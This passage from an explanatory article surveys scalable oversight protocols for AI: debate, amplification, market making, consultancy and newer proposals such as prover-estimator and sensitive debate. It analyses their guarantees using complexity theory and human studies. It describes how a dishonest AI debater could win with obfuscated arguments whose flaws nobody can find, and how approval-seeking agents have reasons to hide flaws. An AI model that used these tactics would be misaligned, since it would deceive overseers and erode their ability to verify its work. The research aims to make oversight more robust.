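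Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened among participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. An answer usually contains some true statements, and people may have trusted the conclusion more each time they confirmed one.

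Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but GPT-4's answers gave the larger group no obvious advantage.

A protocol can reduce this bias by hiding the model's answer from the overseer. In imitative amplification, the overseer works out an answer without seeing the one it will be compared with. Debate can hide which side the model would have chosen, and market making can hide the market maker's forecast. Recursive reward modelling can't avoid the problem, because the overseer has to look at the work. Recchia and colleagues warn that overseers may still guess what the model would say. For example, someone checking whether a model is trustworthy can easily predict that it will claim to be.

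These results are less encouraging than those in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), where people talking to a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought careful questioning had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations went with lower accuracy on factual questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. The gap was larger in a repeat of the experiment, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8.

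The reanalysis suggests that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody evaluates an argument, as long as people know some things the model doesn't. The advantage will shrink as models learn more. However, the link with conversation length is only a correlation, and harder questions may have led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues found no such link on questions about a long text.

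### Counting only the checks that pass

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc propose a rule that would keep people from gaining confidence every time they confirm a minor detail. A person may ask the model anything, but only a passed check counts towards accepting its claim. A check qualifies only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says.

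The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement, such as a speaker not having two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each correct check has at least a 1 in J chance of finding it. If a check fails, the organiser rejects the claim and ends the review.

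People make mistakes, so the rule allows for them. Let q be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and let c be the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable risk of accepting a false claim. If the person runs out of time first, they reject it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that the chance of accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its replies to the earlier checks.

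The proof doesn't require an honest model, but it can require many checks. Suppose a consultant shows seven additions leading to a false total of 43, and the overseer repeatedly picks one at random and checks it without error. At least one addition is wrong, so q, the chance that the false total passes a check, is at most 6/7. The overseer needs 20 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting the total to 5%, but could do the whole sum with seven additions. If a schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, reducing the risk to 5% takes more than 300 checks.

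Random checks save work when each one has a good chance of exposing an error. For example, someone can test whether C is the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B, by choosing a random column of zeros and ones, r, and comparing A(Br) with Cr. This takes much less work than multiplying A by B, and it exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc calculate that five such checks could reduce the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for a person who does the full multiplication once. They assumed the rates of human error behind these figures and did not measure them.

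Longer reviews also give a true claim more chances to be rejected. If the model gives an adequate reply with probability at least a in each round, the chance of accepting a true claim after n rounds is at least (ac)ⁿ. With a = 1 and c = 0.9, this lower bound falls to 35% after ten rounds. The actual chance may be higher, because some human mistakes don't lead to rejection.

The rule could be combined with a critic. In each round, the overseer could make a random check with a fixed probability and otherwise check whatever the critic suspects. With a 50% chance of a random check, the addition example would need 41 passed checks instead of 20 to give the same guarantee, which would hold even if the critic were dishonest. But a good critic could end the review after one check by pointing to the bad addition.

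Nobody has yet tested the rule with people. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc report simulations in which one language model questioned another, but the questioner chose its own challenges and did not follow the rule. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

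## Relying on answers that nobody has checked

Critics and random checks work best on problems that the overseer can at least partly check. For much larger problems, the overseer has to build on model outputs that nobody has verified, such as the subtotals 20 and 21. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling rely on such outputs, as does the version of market making in which traders cite the market maker's predictions.

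### Adding N numbers

Shah pointed out that adding N numbers two at a time takes about log₂ N steps in a debate but about N in market making. For a million numbers, that is about 20 steps in a debate and about a million in market making. Market making would therefore either need far longer exchanges, making training more expensive, or be limited to easier questions.

Hubinger's reply was that market making could match debate if the overseer listened to only two arguments:

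1. The sum of a one-number list is that number.
2. The sum of a longer list is s, because the market maker predicts a for the first half and b for the second half, and a + b = s.

His proof is by induction on the length of the list. If the market maker gives the wrong sum for a one-number list, a trader can earn a reward by using argument 1 to correct it, so training can't settle until the market maker gets these lists right. Suppose it is right about every list shorter than n. For a list of n numbers, a trader can cite only the predictions for the two halves, which are correct, so the only argument the overseer will accept leads to the correct total. If the market maker predicts any other total, a trader can again earn a reward by correcting it. The market maker therefore ends up right about lists of every length, and the overseer never does more than one addition per question.

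The proof describes the end of training. Earlier on, the market maker is often wrong, and a trader could cite a wrong subtotal to an overseer who can't tell. Shah worried that the overseer would then reward many false answers. Another commenter was more hopeful that correct answers would spread from short lists to long ones. If the last number in a list is 12 and the market maker predicts that the rest add up to 143, a trader can argue for 155. An overseer who knows that a half-trained model is more reliable on shorter lists should prefer this argument to one that relies on a longer list.

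### Answers that support each other in a circle

The induction works because every citation leads to a shorter list. If citations don't have to lead to smaller questions, false answers can support each other. In Shah's example, a trader defends the prediction that 8 − 5 = 2 by citing the market maker's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, which a trader can equally defend by citing the first prediction. Both answers are wrong, but each follows from the other. Anyone would notice the error in such short sums, so Shah has in mind equations so long that the overseer can check the rearrangement but not the arithmetic.

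Hubinger thought that, at least in theory, the overseer could make sure that any question a computer can answer leads only to smaller ones. Shah didn't expect people to manage this in practice, because outside arithmetic it is often unclear which of two questions is smaller. For example, whether a witness is honest may depend on whether her story is accurate, and vice versa. Shah thought such circles might be rare, though, since there are usually many ways to argue for the truth and they would all have to fail together. Both wanted to see experiments.

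Amplification has the same weakness, as in the earlier example where the answers to 100 + 100 and 2 × 100 each depended on the other and training could settle on either 150 or 200. Adding more people to the tree doesn't help, because each person passes on the number the last one supplied. Hubinger pointed out that whatever determines which solution training reaches could have a lot of power over the answers.

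Recursive reward modelling should be less exposed to this problem if developers finish training each helper before they train the agent it will help to judge, because the helper can't have learned from that agent's answers. This protection disappears if a single model serves as both helper and agent and keeps learning in both roles.

In a debate, the judge sees the path from the main claim down to the last sub-claim, so an opponent can point out when the path returns to its starting point. A circle longer than the debate is harder to expose. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a rule that helps by deducting a small part of the debaters' score each time they choose a sub-claim to argue about further. A debater with a sound argument can accept these deductions because the argument eventually reaches a claim that the judge can confirm, while a debater who argues in a circle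 keeps losing points without reaching such a claim.

### Comparing protocols by complexity class

Complexity theory groups yes-or-no problems into classes by how fast the time or memory a computer needs to solve them grows as the questions get longer. Researchers use these classes to compare how hard the problems are that each oversight protocol could, in theory, help a person judge.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* defines what it means for a protocol to "access" a complexity class. The overseer can reliably solve any problem in P, the class of problems that computers can solve reasonably quickly, but nothing harder. A protocol accesses a larger class if the overseer has a strategy that makes any model with the best possible training score answer every question in that class correctly. The overseer has to know that the model is optimal, but doesn't have to be able to verify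 its answers.

Hubinger's first list placed amplification and recursive reward modelling in PSPACE, the same class as debate. He soon found that his proof for market making also worked for those two methods. The table shows the updated list, in which each class contains the ones above it.

| Class | What a computer can do with these problems | Protocols |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solve them in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length | Imitation of an unaided person |
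| PSPACE | Solve them with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes | Debate |
| EXP | Solve them in a number of steps that grows exponentially | Amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solve them eventually, with no limit on time or memory | Amplification and market making with pointers |

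In cross-examination, a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent, much as in market making. Pointers are the references to stored text used in strong HCH.

The proof that amplification accesses EXP resembles the induction for addition. Suppose a simple computer could solve a problem in 2¹⁰⁰ steps, reading and rewriting one symbol at a time on a long tape. The overseer can't follow that many steps, but can write down the question "what state is the machine in after step i?", since even 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. To answer it, the overseer asks copies of the model about the machine's state after step i − 1 and the symbols next to its reading position, then applies the machine's rule once. Similar questions cover the rest of the tape. Each question leads only to questions about earlier steps, and the overseer knows how the machine starts. A model that matches the amplified overseer perfectly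 must therefore be right about the first step, which makes it right about the second, and so on to the end.

In Hubinger's proofs for approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling, the overseer rewards the agent for matching an answer worked out in this way, which turns both protocols back into imitation. We can therefore infer little from the protocols' place in the table about what would happen if the overseer instead rewarded whichever answer looked best.

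### Perfect models and perfect overseers

No developer could train a model to be right about all 2¹⁰⁰ steps. One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* made this a general objection. If physical machines can solve only problems in P, and an optimal model would solve harder ones, nobody can build an optimal model. Arguments that a protocol is safe because its optimal model is safe would then not apply to any model that people train.

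Another commenter replied that the classes are only an analogy, because they describe how work grows with the size of a problem, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small logic puzzle from a class thought to be harder than P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. The commenter still found it useful to know what would happen at the optimum, much as a proof that a learning method would succeed with unlimited resources is some reason to trust it. That seems reasonable for ruling protocols out, since a protocol that rewards false answers even at the optimum is unlikely to do better in practice. Passing this test is much weaker evidence in a protocol's favour. Buhl and colleagues accordingly hold that a developer would need to give evidence that training has come close to the game's equilibrium.

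The proofs also need an overseer who never makes mistakes, because errors compound over many steps. A majority vote among judges doesn't remove the mistakes they share, and AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies such errors as a weak point for debate and examines ways to strengthen the protocol against them, but predicts that these will only partly fix the problem.

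### Human judgement as a black box

Consultancy isn't on Hubinger's list, but a well-known theorem suggests that a single agent could be as useful as two debaters. According to the theorem, one untrusted prover can convince a checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE if the checker can ask random questions.

The proof rewrites the whole problem as algebra. True and false become 1 and 0, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The checker then tests the formula with other numbers, such as x = 7, which is very likely to expose a false claim. This method fails if part of the problem is a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. A person can judge any actual clause, but the algebra also needs verdicts for values that don't correspond to any clause.

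Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, therefore argues that a proof about oversight should still hold when human judgement is a black box, meaning that the parties can question a person but can't inspect or rewrite the process that produces the answers. Complexity theorists say that such a proof "relativises".

Debate meets this requirement. Any PSPACE problem can be written as ∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … φ, an extended form of the formula used for recursive reward modelling. One debater chooses each x and the other chooses each y, and the argument still works if evaluating φ involves asking a person. Hubinger's step-by-step proofs seem to meet the requirement too, because the overseer could supply an answer whenever a step needed human judgement. Irving calls the requirement a heuristic, and meeting it is not enough to make a protocol useful. He describes the results that depend on pointers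 as "very silly", because no real computer has unlimited memory.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) asked in *How to Avoid Debate* whether a single agent could ever be enough when human judgement is a black box. Other researchers had already proved that no single-agent method works for every problem. If a conclusion depends on a thousand human judgements all being right, the overseer has to check all thousand, because the agent could have lied about any of them.

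Chen and colleagues found methods that work when the conclusion is robust, meaning it stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. The agent commits to its record of the judgements before the overseer spot-checks a few, so it can't alter the record to suit the checks. In their most efficient version, the number of checks grows in proportion to 1/ε. For example, if a false conclusion requires at least 5% of the judgements to be wrong, 59 random checks will find a wrong one about 95% of the time, whether the record contains a thousand judgements or a million.

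This gives some theoretical support to a form of consultancy, though one far more restricted than the conversations in the experiments. All parties must agree in advance on the exact procedure for turning judgements into a conclusion. A sum that relied on a person for each addition would not qualify, because one wrong addition changes the total. Chen and colleagues suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, but asking several people helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

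### Errors that nobody can find

The original proof for debate also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano saw what can go wrong without it when they had people debate physics problems. They chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Even after they fixed several other problems with the rules, a dishonest debater could often win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find.

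Even when both debaters know that the conclusion is false, the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being the flawed one. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In either case, whichever step the judge checks will almost certainly be right.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a 617-digit number called RSA-2048. Quick tests prove that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far beyond the computing power of either debater. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range like this until the debate ends. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring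 is much harder than testing for primes. They are more worried by the physics arguments, which looked much like honest ones.

In a general recipe for such arguments, a debater defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and the opponent may have no idea which. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 assertions is false.

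Honest arguments can be just as delicate. One honest argument about physics had around 30 steps when only partly expanded, and the largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

They concluded that a large argument can be trusted only if random checks would probably find a flaw. The argument must be either short enough to check or robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong. In complexity terms, debaters restricted to P can establish answers only in MA, not PSPACE. MA contains roughly the problems whose solutions a checker can confirm quickly, with a small chance of error.

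Amplification has the same problem when the overseer asks sub-questions that the model can't answer. Nobody can always tell a good set of sub-questions from a bad one without working through the whole tree, as explained in a reply under the same post. But in imitative amplification no party is rewarded for inventing such questions, so they would have to arise by accident.

The other protocols share this risk to different degrees. In recursive reward modelling, the agent is rewarded for approval, so it has a reason to produce work whose flaws no helper can find. The helper will then honestly report that it found none. A consultant can hide flaws more easily, because the judge has no one to look for them, even those a capable critic could find. In market making, a later trader can't profit from correcting an error it can't find. The overseer is protected if it checks every argument in full,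 but it loses that protection once traders can cite unverified predictions.

One solution is to make the debaters write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that two debaters with realistic computing power can then establish the result of any polynomial-time computation while asking people only a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is. But for a large computer program, the debaters would have to document why every piece of the code works, whereas the original debate was attractive because nobody had to write most of the argument.

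### Betting on where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the unwritten argument but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. The prover answers the question and splits its case into sub-claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a sub-claim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it further. In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's new probabilities with the one it gave before, and in the last round it compares them with a human judgement. The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover got the direction right, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

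Suppose a dishonest prover claims that a number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges, one of which contains a factor that nobody can find. The estimator gives each claim of "no factor here" a 90% chance of being true. The range the prover picks probably has no factor, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that range into ten, the next estimate is off by about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument, because it doesn't know where the error is either.

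However, an estimator can also cast doubt on a correct argument by giving many of its sub-claims slightly low probabilities. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε chance. Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning it would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of its q sub-claims to be true, ρ equals q.

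Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for arguments d levels deep:

- An honest prover that has a ρ-stable argument and can answer all its sub-questions will earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator needing only moderately more computation that limits the prover's average reward to p/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small error, where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

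Together these give the prover a reason to be honest. The limit on a dishonest prover holds even for unstable arguments, so instability doesn't lead the protocol to reward falsehoods. But the protocol will reject some correct answers when the prover knows only unstable arguments for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for exact subjects such as mathematics and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

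The first version of the paper based its main theorem on a faulty definition of stability, an error that the July 2026 revision corrects. Several limitations remain. The estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra sub-claim per round, so each round can have only a few. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, not each question. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, because the procedure that constructs it uses the true answers at every step. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

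### Checking at random

Some of the same researchers later helped write *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The opponent then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the prover has to split that one. After d levels, a person judges the single claim that is left.

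Suppose the prover says that a statistical method is justified because 66 of 99 published papers support it. If most of the 99 don't support it, at least 17 of the 66 must be misdescribed, so picking one of the 66 at random finds an error about a quarter of the time. If the prover claims only 50 supporting papers, a single error would overturn the majority, and the opponent wins by pointing this out. Li, Xun and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that people should distrust any argument that rests on fuzzy judgements and would collapse if one of them were wrong.

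A false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels in the argument. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64 per debate, so 191 debates would expose a false answer about 95% of the time. With 99 sub-claims at each level, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements.

The guarantee applies to every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The opponent doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, or even to have an opinion about them, so a debater gains nothing by hiding an error in an obfuscated argument. The prover still has to know the answers and find a stable way to argue for them.

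Applying this protocol to the eight numbers also shows that Shah's log N figure depends on a debater being able to find the error. A total is right only if both subtotals are, so ρ is 2 and the argument has three levels. Random choices would find the error in a total of 43 only one time in eight, or one time in N for N numbers. An opponent who can add picks the half containing the error every time and needs only log₂ N steps. If neither debater can find the error, catching it takes about N steps.

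Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the number of judgements needed to reliably detect a false answer grows at least as fast as ρᵈ. That number includes the assistant's predictions of human judgement, and the limit holds even if the overseer can see the whole argument and has an honest assistant. A helper in recursive reward modelling would face the same limit if it had no other way to find errors. To avoid this limit, researchers would have to use some structure in human judgement or some ability of the opponent that the model leaves out.

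It isn't clear how many real questions have stable arguments. AISI expects most to include at least one unstable point. For example, an AI system may have to decide what a vague question means before it gathers any evidence, and if it gets that wrong, more evidence won't correct the answer. The overseer could also become far too confident by counting related evidence separately. If most of the 66 supporting papers used the same faulty data, together they would be little more than one piece of evidence.
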